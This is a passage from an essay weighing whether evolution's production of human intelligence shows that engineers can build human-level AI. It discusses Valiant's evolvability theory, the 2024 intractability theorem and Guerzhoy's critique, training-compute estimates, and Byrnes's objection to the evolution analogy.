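Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to AI in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a programming assistant that rewrites its own code, tests each new version and keeps an archive of earlier ones. Its score on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. Its language model stayed the same, so evolution improved the tools around the model and the way the assistant used them.

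These systems show that informed mutations can greatly reduce the search required. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of suggestions, whereas Baum's programs made no progress in millions of generations. However, the mutations are no longer blind, because the language model has learned from a vast amount of human-written code. The results are good evidence of what engineers can do by combining selection with human knowledge, but they do not test whether a blind search could succeed on a large enough computer.

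The systems also need a score that a computer can calculate quickly and that is hard to satisfy by accident. Matrix multiplication and data-centre scheduling have one. For general intelligence, people would have to devise a long series of such tests, and a program that did well on them might still fail at everything the tests left out.

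## What learning theory says about the step from evolution to engineering

Experiments with evolutionary programs have not settled what selection can achieve. Some computer scientists have looked for proofs using learning theory, the study of how much data and computation it takes to learn something. Some of their results suggest that a learning program can do whatever selection can, which would support premise 3′, the step from "non-hard for evolution" to "not extremely difficult for engineers". Other results seem to show that no feasible program could learn to behave like a person.

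### Evolution as a kind of learning

In *Evolvability*, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (2009) asked which mechanisms selection can produce in a realistic population within a realistic number of generations, without improbable events. In his model, n variables describe an organism's circumstances, and each is either +1 or −1. For example, one variable might be +1 when a cell is making a certain protein and −1 when it isn't. The target function, f, gives the best response, also +1 or −1, to every combination of the variables. The organism's genes determine its actual responses, which are given by another function, r.

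Valiant measures how close r is to f by its performance. The organism gains a point when its response matches the target and loses a point when it doesn't, so its average score is

Perf(r) = Σ f(x) r(x) D(x)

where D(x) is the proportion of the time that circumstances x occur. An organism that is always right scores 1, and one that is right half the time scores 0.

In each generation, r can mutate into a limited number of variants, which make up its neighbourhood. Selection tests every variant on a sample of experiences. If any beat r by a set margin, one of them replaces it. Otherwise r stays the same or drifts to a variant that does about equally well.

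The numbers of variants, experiences and generations must all stay within polynomial limits, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of n, the number of variables, and of 1/ε, where ε is the permitted shortfall from a perfect score. With 100 variables, the polynomial n² is 10,000, whereas the exponential 2ⁿ is about 10^30. Valiant calls a class of target functions evolvable if selection can very probably get within ε of a perfect score on any target in the class, from any starting point, within these limits.

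### Two small examples

Valiant proved that monotone conjunctions are evolvable when all combinations of the variables' values are equally common. A monotone conjunction is +1 only when every variable on a certain list is +1. A mutation can add a variable to the organism's list, remove one or swap one for another, so there are at most about n² variants to test. The table shows one way selection could find a target whose list is x₁ and x₄, starting from an empty list, which always gives the response +1.

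| Mutation | Organism's list | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | Empty | −0.5 |
| Add x₂ | x₂ | 0 |
| Add x₁ | x₁, x₂ | 0.5 |
| Add x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₄ | 0.75 |
| Remove x₂ | x₁, x₄ | 1 |

The first mutation adds x₂, which is irrelevant to the target. The mutation still helps, because the right response is usually −1 and the longer list produces −1 more often. Once x₁ and x₄ are both on the list, x₂ only causes mistakes, and selection removes it. The number of generations needed grows only slightly faster than n.

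Selection cannot find parity functions in this way. A parity function is +1 when an odd number of the variables on its list are +1. If the organism's list differs from the target's by even one variable, the organism is right exactly half the time and scores 0. A nearly right list therefore scores no better than a completely wrong one, and there are 2ⁿ possible lists. Valiant showed that no other way of encoding or mutating the functions would solve this problem.

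A program that can examine individual cases can learn parity easily. Each case and its correct answer give an equation about which variables are on the list, and with enough equations the program can work out the list. Some tasks are therefore quick for a learner but not for selection.

*Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (Fidalgo and Ye, 2025) ran the model on a computer with up to 50 variables. Parity never evolved with more than five variables. Monotone conjunctions evolved in little more than one generation, which is suspiciously fast for a search that changes one or two variables at a time. The probable reason is that long conjunctions are almost never satisfied. Ten variables are all +1 in only one case out of 1,024, so an organism that always responds −1 scores 0.998 without having found any of them. That high average score would be of little use to the organism if the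 one case it gets wrong were the arrival of a predator.

### Whatever can evolve can be learned

In 1984, Valiant proposed a definition of learning that became standard. The learner sees random examples with the right answers and must find, in polynomial time, a function that is probably approximately correct. He later proved that every evolvable class is learnable in this sense. The proof is simple because the learner can imitate selection by generating the same variants, scoring each on the examples and keeping the ones that selection would have kept.

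The result also holds for a learner restricted to what the computer scientist Michael Kearns called statistical queries. This learner can query only approximate frequencies, such as the proportion of cases in which x₂ is +1 and the right answer is −1, and has no access to individual examples.

Vitaly Feldman found in 2008 that selection can evolve exactly those classes of functions that a learner can learn solely by proposing functions and being told how closely each one correlates with the target. He and Valiant explain this equivalence in *The Learning Power of Evolution*.

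This equivalence makes precise one handicap of a blind process. Selection acts only on an overall score, while an engineer can also see which cases went wrong. Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution for much the same reason. This advantage can be enormous, as the parity example shows, and the imitation proof shows that a learner never has to do worse than selection.

The equivalence also suggests that selection is more powerful than the word "blind" implies. When the mix of circumstances is fixed, selection can learn every class that was known in 2008 to be learnable from statistical queries. The advantage of seeing individual cases may therefore be small on many problems, and we cannot defend 3′ by assuming that it is as large as it is for parity. However, selection is strictly weaker than learning from statistical queries when a single mutation scheme has to work for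 every mix of circumstances.

### What the model leaves open

These theorems support 3′ only if human intelligence belongs to a class of functions that selection can learn, and the classes that Valiant proved evolvable are far simpler than a brain. He suggested that complex organisms arise in stages. Selection first produces some simple functions, whose outputs then serve as variables for another layer. Any number of layers can accumulate as long as each one is beneficial by itself.

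Within each stage, selection moves steadily towards its target without relying on luck. But Valiant attributes the succession of suitable targets to a "serendipitous combination" of the environment and the results of earlier stages. If such a succession was very improbable, human intelligence was hard to evolve even though each stage was easy. The model therefore makes premise 2′, that evolution produced human intelligence fairly reliably, neither more nor less likely.

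Even with a polynomial limit, the computation may also be too large to carry out. A learner that imitates selection has to do all of selection's work, so the proof offers no shortcut over rerunning evolution. To guarantee that monotone conjunctions evolve, Valiant's proof uses roughly (n/ε)⁶ experiences to test each variant. Feldman and Valiant give the example of the 20,000 or so human genes, each of which switches on or off depending on the proteins that the others produce. With 20,000 variables and a required score of 0.9, the formula gives about 6 × 10^31 experiences per variant, more than ten times the number of prokaryotes alive today. A more careful proof might need far fewer.

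Finally, the learner needs the same feedback that selection provided. Organisms were tested by whether they lived or died, so nobody had to know the target function, whereas engineers would have to devise their own tests. Valiant recognised this difficulty. He thought that people might have to approach human-level systems as a learning task covering both what our ancestors learned through evolution and what each person learns in a lifetime, and he noted that suitable training data are hard to find.

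### Moving the hard problem to evolution

Cognitive scientists have a related puzzle about how people manage to act sensibly, because choosing the action with the highest expected benefit is NP-hard, like the search for compact programs that Baum described. According to three popular theories, evolution gave us minds that avoid this calculation. In the first theory, the mind is a toolbox of simple rules of thumb. In the second, it consists of many specialised modules. In the third, people balance the quality of a decision against the time and effort of thinking about it.

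In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) argue that these theories only move the difficulty to evolution. They describe evolution's task as a search for a mind of the permitted type whose actions are good enough on average, given a set of situations and a measure of how good each action is in each situation. They prove that this problem is NP-hard for all three types by showing that a fast way to solve it would also quickly solve a puzzle already known to be NP-hard, in which one must choose groups of three items from a given list so that every item appears exactly once.

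They also found that a mind that finds the best action by checking every option is easy to evolve. A single short program can do this in any environment, so evolution would have little to adapt. But the program would be far too slow for an animal to use.

Rich and colleagues argue that mutation and selection amount to a randomised search, so evolution is subject to the same limits as any other computation, even if it works by chance and doesn't try to solve problems. This is right, and Valiant's theory depends on the same idea. But, as with Baum's argument, NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and evolution had to succeed only in the situations that arose on Earth.

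Rich and colleagues accept something like this. They would bet that minds put together many of their own strategies rather than getting them all from evolution. They also suspect that the world is "friendly", meaning that it tends to present tasks that minds and evolution can handle. They admit that this is "still not an explanation", though it indicates where one might be found.

### The 2024 theorem

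Three of these researchers, Patricia Rich, Ronald de Haan and Iris van Rooij, later worked on a theorem directly about AI. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to create a human-like mind through machine learning. She can draw as many samples as she likes from a distribution D, each consisting of a situation and something a person might do in it. Her samples contain no errors, and she can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

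The task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of at most a given length K whose behaviour is appropriate slightly more often than chance. If people might do any of 10 things in a situation and there are 1,000 possible behaviours, random choice is appropriate 1% of the time, and the program has to do a little better than that. The method for finding the program only needs a chance of success that is not negligible, meaning that it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of n, where n is now the length of the description of a situation.

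To prove that no fast method exists, van Rooij and colleagues use a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody supplies samples of questions with yes-or-no answers and promises that one of two things is true:

- A short, fast program answers every question correctly.
- No program of that length does noticeably better than guessing.

The problem is to decide which. This sounds easy, but a 2022 result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara implies that it is intractable.

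The proof then runs as follows:

1. Suppose that Dr. Ingenia has a fast method for AI-by-Learning.
2. Give it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, as if the questions were situations and the answers were human behaviour.
3. Run it several times and test the programs it produces on new samples.
4. If the best program clearly beats guessing, a perfect program must exist. If none does, there is very probably no such program.

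A fast method for AI-by-Learning would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly as well. Since nothing can do that, Dr. Ingenia's method cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues accept that the mind is a kind of computation and that human-level AI is possible in principle, but they deny that engineers can produce it in practice, at least in the next few decades. They argue that any attempt to learn human behaviour in realistic situations would require astronomical resources. They conclude that AI systems built in the short run are "decoys" that seem human only until somebody tests them rigorously, and that this is also true of systems meant to reproduce substantial parts of the mind, such as language and perception. Building the parts separately would not help, because a fast way to make and join them would itself be a fast way to make the whole.

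*Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in Current Directions in Psychological Science, relies on the same conclusion. It warns psychologists against treating AI systems as minds or as theories of the mind, and against substituting them for human participants.

### How could minds have evolved?

If producing human-like behaviour is so hard, we need to explain how people came to exist. In the 2024 paper, van Rooij and colleagues explain why AI systems can look successful, but their main argument does not address evolution. The closest answer is the 2020 suggestion that the world offers favourable conditions and that evolution was only partly responsible for human behaviour.

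Unless evolution was extraordinarily lucky, it is a counterexample to the claim that no feasible process can make a human-level mind. That claim is broader than the theorem. Evolution does not directly contradict the theorem, because Dr. Ingenia has to copy human behaviour from samples, whereas natural selection had no people to copy and responded only to survival and reproduction.

Appealing to the length of evolutionary history would not help. Suppose the work doubled with every binary digit in the description of a situation. A description of 1,000 digits, enough to store about 125 characters of text, would then require about 10^301 operations. Cotra's estimate for all the animal brains in history is about 10^41. Evolution could then have succeeded only by the kind of luck described in Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario. Someone could accept this and appeal to the observation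 selection effect, but they would then be objecting to premise 2′ and would need evidence that human intelligence was that improbable.

But if the world is friendly, engineers too need only a method that works on the problems it actually presents. The proof does not allow for this, because it requires Dr. Ingenia's method to handle any samples that the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies.

Children pose an even bigger problem for the theorem. A child learns to behave like a person from a limited and untidy set of examples, and does far better than chance. Children can do this because they inherit a brain that suits the task. But the theorem is supposed to cover every possible method, including, if the mind is a computation, one that starts with a simulated infant brain. Engineers don't know how to write that program, but this doesn't prove that no fast method exists.

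### Guerzhoy's reply

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that van Rooij and colleagues use the letter D in two ways. When they introduce the problem, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in their proof it is any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. A method might work very well on human behaviour and fail on the artificial samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, in which case the contradiction does not arise.

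Guerzhoy supports this by changing the subject of the theorem. Nothing in the mathematics refers to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for photographs in ImageNet", a well-known collection of images, without otherwise changing the proof. It would then show that no program can feasibly learn to label those photographs, but a neural network learned to do so successfully in 2012. The proof could even be used to "prove" that a program cannot learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

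A defender might correctly answer that ImageNet photographs have a fixed size, while the theorem is about what happens as situations become more complex. But people also deal with situations of limited complexity, and the theorem gives no figure for the size at which learning becomes infeasible. Valiant's polynomial limits have the same weakness, since they give no figure for what is feasible in practice.

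Guerzhoy argues that the mistake is to treat one case as though it were the worst case. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together is NP-hard in general, but it is easy when each condition mentions only two variables. The general result therefore doesn't show that a particular list is difficult. Human behaviour is also highly structured. For example, people playing chess mostly make legal moves, and the scenes people look at have regular patterns. Van Rooij and colleagues did not show that behaviour with this much structure is hard to learn.

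"Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science" describes its result as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task, because Dr. Ingenia has better data than any real engineer. Guerzhoy answers that the paper makes her task easier in some ways but harder in another, because it requires her method to work on arbitrary data. A real engineer with worse data could still have an easier task if the method only had to work on a narrower range of data.

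Guerzhoy's criticism is correct. The published version still gives an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance to the method that is supposed to learn human behaviour. The theorem is sound if it is about methods that must learn from any distribution, but then it shows only that some simple functions are not learnable, which computer scientists have known since Valiant's work in 1984.

### Could someone repair the proof?

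Guerzhoy does not prove that human behaviour is learnable, and he considers how one might try to show that it isn't. This would require either defining the distribution of human behaviour mathematically, which nobody has done, or finding an important part of it that is provably hard to learn.

The ability to follow instructions is one candidate. People can carry out many algorithms with pen and paper, perhaps including some whose results are practically impossible to predict from examples. If so, a sample of human behaviour would contain functions as difficult as those in the proof. Guerzhoy replies that the data might also include the written steps, which could make the task much easier. With parity, for example, the final answers alone offer no partial improvements for selection to favour, but if the environment rewarded the parity of two variables, then three, then four, each stage would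 need only a short search.

Leaving the steps out can make the task impossible for uninteresting reasons. For instance, nobody can learn to predict a message that a person has encrypted with a secret random key. But a machine can match that person's ability by encrypting messages with a key of its own, without being able to predict theirs.

Van Rooij and colleagues write about "human-like or human-level" minds, but their whole theorem concerns AI-by-Learning, which is only about producing the behaviours that people would produce. Human-level AI has to perform as well as people, but it does not have to behave as they do. A chess program that beats every human player has exceeded human performance at chess, even if it seldom chooses the move a person would make. A repaired proof would show that imitating people is infeasible, but engineers might still reach the human level without imitating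 people, as natural selection did.

Van Rooij and colleagues are still right that nobody has proved human-level AI to be inevitable, and Guerzhoy agrees. No method learns everything, so a successful one must have built-in assumptions, called inductive biases, that suit its subject. The network that learned to label photographs had a structure well suited to images. Guerzhoy allows that people may never find biases that suit general intelligence equally well, though nobody has shown that finding them is mathematically impossible. Experiments are needed to determine how far present systems already have such biases.

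Valiant's theorem and the 2024 theorem are therefore compatible, since learners can master every evolvable class but not every class. If human intelligence evolved in stages that each belonged to an evolvable class, then a learner with the same feedback could master each stage too, and the hard cases in the 2024 proof are irrelevant. To use learning theory against 3′, a critic would have to explain why engineers cannot get that feedback. Engineers might be unable to construct the succession of targets that led from simple nervous systems to ours, or to score candidates at each stage as easily as nature did.

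## What trained AI systems show about the argument

To evolve a mind, engineers would need a long series of tests like those natural selection happened to provide. AI developers have mostly avoided this problem by training a neural network to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing, then training it further on tasks whose results they can score. This method produced the leading systems of late 2026, so we can compare the evolutionary argument's conclusion with real machines.

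### The computation it took

Epoch AI estimates how much computation was used to train notable models. The largest estimate in its table is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), a newsletter post, the New York Times used Epoch's estimates in October 2026 to put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that September, at nearly 10^27 FLOP.

These figures are outsiders' guesses. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, points out that the companies know the true figures but seldom publish them, that Epoch's estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that almost no estimates exist for the leading models of the past year. An error of that size, about one and a half orders of magnitude, is small compared with the differences in this table, which compares a training run of 10^27 FLOP with the biological estimates from earlier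 sections.

| Biological quantity | FLOP | Compared with a run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| One human life to age thirty, simple neurons | 10^23 | 10,000 times less |
| The same life, electrically realistic neurons | 10^26 | About 10 times less |
| Evolution, Cotra's estimate | 10^41 | 10^14 times more |
| Evolution, simple neurons | 3 × 10^44 | 3 × 10^17 times more |
| Evolution, most detailed neurons | 3 × 10^51 | 3 × 10^24 times more |

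The gap between the training run and evolution is therefore at least 14 orders of magnitude. This slightly overstates the difference, because evolution's total includes all its failures, whereas "training compute" covers only the final run, as Epoch AI explains in an article on GPT-5, and leaves out developers' many experiments. OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. But even if experiments took a thousand times as much computation as the final run, the gap would still be 11 orders of magnitude.

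Epoch AI estimates that one of the largest AI data centres, at New Carlisle in Indiana, has the computing power of about 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 of the relevant floating-point operations (FLOP) per second, so the site could perform at most about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in a year. It would need about five trillion years to perform 10^41 FLOP.

Developers did not have to repeat evolution's computation to give these systems the abilities they have. Premise 3″, that people will soon have computers fast enough to rerun the relevant selection, is still untested because nobody needed to try rerunning it.

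The evolutionary argument did not predict how much computation these systems would take to train or when they would be built. Its premises would have been just as consistent with a training run of 10^20 or 10^38 FLOP. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. The K computer could have done that much computation in about a year in 2012, but GPT-3 depends on a network design called the Transformer, which Google researchers published only in 2017. Nobody could have learned from the history of life that this idea was missing or how soon someone would have it.

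The growth in spending was just as hard to foresee. Shulman and Bostrom assumed that ordinary computers would gain one order of magnitude every 6.7 years. AlexNet, the best-known neural network of 2012, took 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP to train on two graphics cards. Fourteen years later, the largest training runs use about nine orders of magnitude more. Epoch attributes most of the growth since 2010 to higher spending. If training runs kept growing at the recent rate of about fivefold a year, they would reach 10^41 FLOP in twenty years, but nobody could pay for one that large.

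### How close the machines are to people

In some fields, the best AI systems are well past the human level. In its announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says the model helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out.

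Trained AI systems do less well at ordinary work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The models are improving, but Astra still missed more than a quarter of the marks.

In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its general index of ability, on real tasks from its staff's work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Many people would probably fail the same test, since Epoch's staff include researchers and engineers.

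Human-level AI, in the sense used here, must match people in virtually all cognitive domains of interest. On this evidence, the systems of late 2026 fall somewhat short, because even the best did not meet one employer's standard for its staff. Chalmers's threshold, the intelligence of an average human, is lower, and the best systems have probably passed it for work done in text.

### The dispute over whether it has arrived

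Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, reports that OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as likely marking the onset of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the company's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with the words in Franzen's title. OpenAI has a commercial interest in making this claim, but Chen and colleagues, who don't share that interest, reached a similar conclusion in their Nature comment.

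Doubters point to how the systems perform when given a job. Martindale (2026), in *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, accepts that the model is capable but finds many of the usual weaknesses in its benchmark results. Epoch's test, which found a failure at the ordinary duties of a research institute, is stronger evidence for the doubters. It is hard to see how a system that fails at those duties could meet OpenAI's definition of AGI, which covers most valuable work.

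Forecasts are similarly divided. According to Sarma and colleagues, some credible forecasters in early 2026, including leaders of the leading AI laboratories, expected AGI within one to four years. Prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. The Forecasting Research Institute published much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its panel estimated when AI would outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have excellent records of past predictions.

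These forecasters were not all answering the same question. A system could do most valuable work as well as a typical person and still perform worse than the best tenth of surgeons' advisers, tax lawyers and translators. Sarma and colleagues report that different framings of the same definition shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. They also report that people with similar training who look at the same data still disagree considerably once the definitions are settled.

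There is reason to be cautious about the panel's dates, because forecasts of this kind have changed quickly and are likely to change again. The panel answered in April and May 2026, before OpenAI released either Astra model. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer when the survey was repeated a year later.

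The outcome of this dispute hardly matters to the evolutionary argument. Chalmers allowed centuries for human-level AI to arrive, and even the panel's dates are within forty years of his paper.

### Learning from what people wrote

A more serious objection is that developers trained these systems on a vast record of intelligent behaviour, while natural selection had no such examples to start from. The people who produced that record had brains that had already evolved and a culture that already included algebra, law and programming. Developers may therefore have copied what evolution produced without showing anything about how hard it is to produce intelligence from scratch.

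Parekh cites Epoch's estimate that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of public text. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model reads. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion of them in 2024. Epoch expects developers to have used the whole stock between 2026 and 2032.

The amount of human thinking behind the training data can be roughly estimated from the number of people who have ever lived, about 100 billion. At 10^23 FLOP for each life to age thirty, assuming simple neurons, together they performed about 10^34 FLOP. That is ten million times the computation of GPT-6 Astra's training run, so developers benefited from a great deal of computation they did not have to perform. It is also about a thirty-billionth of the evolutionary total for the same kind of neuron. But these quantities cannot simply be added up and compared, because each of those people began life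 with a brain that the rest of the evolutionary computation had gone into designing.

The objection does not weaken the conclusion that engineers can build human-level AI, because that conclusion does not require them to start from nothing. Turing planned to educate his child machine. Any engineers who attempt the task will also have plenty of writing to use, since a species without records would not develop computers. Premise 3′, that engineers will not find the problem extremely difficult if evolution did not, is about engineers who have such writing.

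The objection does weaken the inference from AI developers' success to how much luck evolution needed. If developers had evolved a mind from random programs using 10^27 FLOP, we could conclude that minds are easy to find, and so that evolution probably needed little luck. But their actual success shows that a mind is fairly easy to find for someone who already has a large body of human writing, which is compatible with human intelligence having been a fluke.

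How much AI systems depend on human examples varies with the subject, and in Go they turned out not to need them. AlphaGo Lee, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, began by imitating games between strong human players. Epoch's table lists its training computation as 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, was given only the rules and learned by playing against itself. It used about a third as much computation and beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

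Go, however, has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, so a program can generate its own feedback without limit. Mathematics is similar once a computer can check proofs. A model that proves an open conjecture cannot have copied the proof from anybody, although it learned the surrounding mathematics from people. Most other subjects have no such checker. Parekh reports Epoch's view that training on machine-made data has so far brought reliable gains mainly in narrow areas such as mathematics and coding. If the objection is right about subjects without a checker, progress in them should slow once developers run out of human text. On Epoch's dates, we should be able to see within a few years whether this happens.

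### Who designs the learner

Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, objected to a different part of the comparison. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he argued that human-level AI would probably not come from an automatic search that produces an intelligence by adjusting a network. Many writers picture training this way, as a fast version of evolution.

Byrnes broke the analogy into three parts. First, an outer algorithm automatically searches for an inner one, as natural selection searched for the brain. Second, the outer algorithm does most of the design, so people who look at the result don't know why it learns at all. Third, the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without further evolution. He thought any two of these might be true of human-level AI, but not all three.

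He prefers to compare evolution to the engineers, the genome to the code they write, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and the adult to the trained model. This is close to Turing's idea of a child machine.

His reasons were partly historical. Nobody invented a flying machine by running an evolutionary search over body plans, and people had written every well-known learning algorithm. He also argued that automatic search suits programs that are quick to run and too complicated for a person to write, such as one that recognises lorries in photographs, which a computer can test thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms follow a few general principles, so they are simple enough for a person to write, but a single trial can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each candidate must learn for months before anyone can score it, a search gets too few results to do much more than adjust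 some settings.

He thought that a successful search would produce a slow machine. If the inner algorithm has to sort a list and the programmers did not know this, the network will have to imitate sorting by multiplying matrices, which takes far longer than the ordinary sorting instructions a programmer would have used.

One commenter on the post complained that Byrnes had ignored research in which automatic searches invent learning algorithms, including a 2021 paper by Co-Reyes and colleagues whose search rediscovered a standard method called temporal-difference learning. Byrnes answered that Co-Reyes and colleagues had deliberately included the known methods among the candidates and had supplied thousands of lines of their own code. He calculated that the search contributed at most 104 bits, whereas Baum estimated the useful program in human DNA at 80 million bits.

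GPT-3 was a harder case for Byrnes. Given a few examples of a new task, it could often do the task without any change to its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent, the method that adjusts them, had apparently produced a way of learning that no programmer had written. Byrnes conceded part of this, but he thought a model with fixed weights could only recombine ideas it already had, much as a person who has never seen a banana hat understands one immediately. Each idea in linear algebra builds on many others, so the connections in a person's brain have to change to learn it, and he expected an AI to need something equivalent. A commenter asked why an AI could not store its new ideas in an external memory and read them back.

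Another commenter accepted that searches for learning algorithms had made disappointing progress, but thought a fully automatic approach could still work with more computation, perhaps 10^33 operations instead of 10^28. The same commenter doubted that a badly matched network would be much slower, and guessed that the slowdown would be well under a factor of ten for almost any algorithm people care about.

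Five years later, Byrnes looks right that people would design the learning algorithms, as they did with the Transformer and its training methods. His view of the limits of a trained model looks weaker. GPT-6 Astra helped to solve open problems in mathematics. If its weights stayed fixed while it did so, as is usual, it probably built long chains of new ideas by writing them down as it went, roughly as the first commenter had suggested. It also took nearly 10^27 FLOP, less than either of the second commenter's figures, though human text made its task easier than the one the commenter had in mind.

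Byrnes's objection doesn't undermine premise 3′, because he expected people to succeed by ordinary engineering and thought the principles of learning were simple. He argued that evolution still took so long because a good learning algorithm needs a large enough brain and a culture full of ideas to reach human intelligence, and early humans gained nothing by sharing ideas until others were listening, a problem programmers don't have.

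The meaning of the gap in computation depends on whether training corresponds to evolution or to a childhood. Evolution used at least 10^14 times as much computation as training did, but training used up to 10,000 times the 10^23 FLOP that one brain uses to reach adulthood. If training corresponds to a childhood, the counterpart of evolution would be the history of AI research, in which thousands of people thought of designs, tried them and kept the better ones. One commenter proposed adding this to Byrnes's comparison, with code libraries competing for users as organisms compete to reproduce. Much of that search took place in researchers' heads, and nobody has counted it in FLOP.

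### Confirmation or redundancy

If engineers have built human-level AI, or are about to, the conclusion of the evolutionary argument is true. This does not show that the argument was a good one, because bad premises can lead to a true conclusion. Several other arguments, including Moravec's extrapolation of hardware prices, reached the same conclusion. Such machines are evidence against the view, held by Landgrebe and Smith among others, that engineers would fail. They do not support the evolutionary argument more than the other reasons for expecting success.

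Trained AI systems also provide little support for the argument's individual premises. Premise 3′ is a conditional, so it is trivially true once engineers succeed, whether or not evolution's success had anything to do with theirs. Premise 2′, that human intelligence is non-hard for evolution, gains a little support. Under Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence scenario, workable algorithms are extremely rare, so it would be surprising that gradient descent on a fairly simple network found one. But this support is limited because the network had human text to guide it, which evolution lacked.

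The earlier invented example, in which evolution had run 10^30 trials and engineers could run 10^20, shows why the evolutionary argument would be redundant if the engineers succeeded. If each of their trials was worth one blind trial, their success would show that the problem needed no more than 10^20, and learning that evolution solved it with 10^30 would add nothing. A working machine is better evidence that something is possible than any inference, just as the airplane flights of 1903 made birds unnecessary as evidence that heavy things can fly.

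Before trained AI systems offered direct evidence, the evidence from evolution was useful to some readers. In 2012, a reader who put the chance of human-level AI this century at 5% because minds seemed too complicated to build would have been right to raise that estimate. The evidence added nothing for a reader who already believed engineers could build such a system, and neither reader could have used it to predict that a system like GPT-6 Astra was fourteen years away.

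The argument still has some use wherever machines lag behind people. A child can learn to recognise an animal from a few pictures, using a brain that evolution produced. Anyone who thinks engineers cannot build a machine that learns this quickly has to explain why evolution, a blind process, could produce a brain that does.
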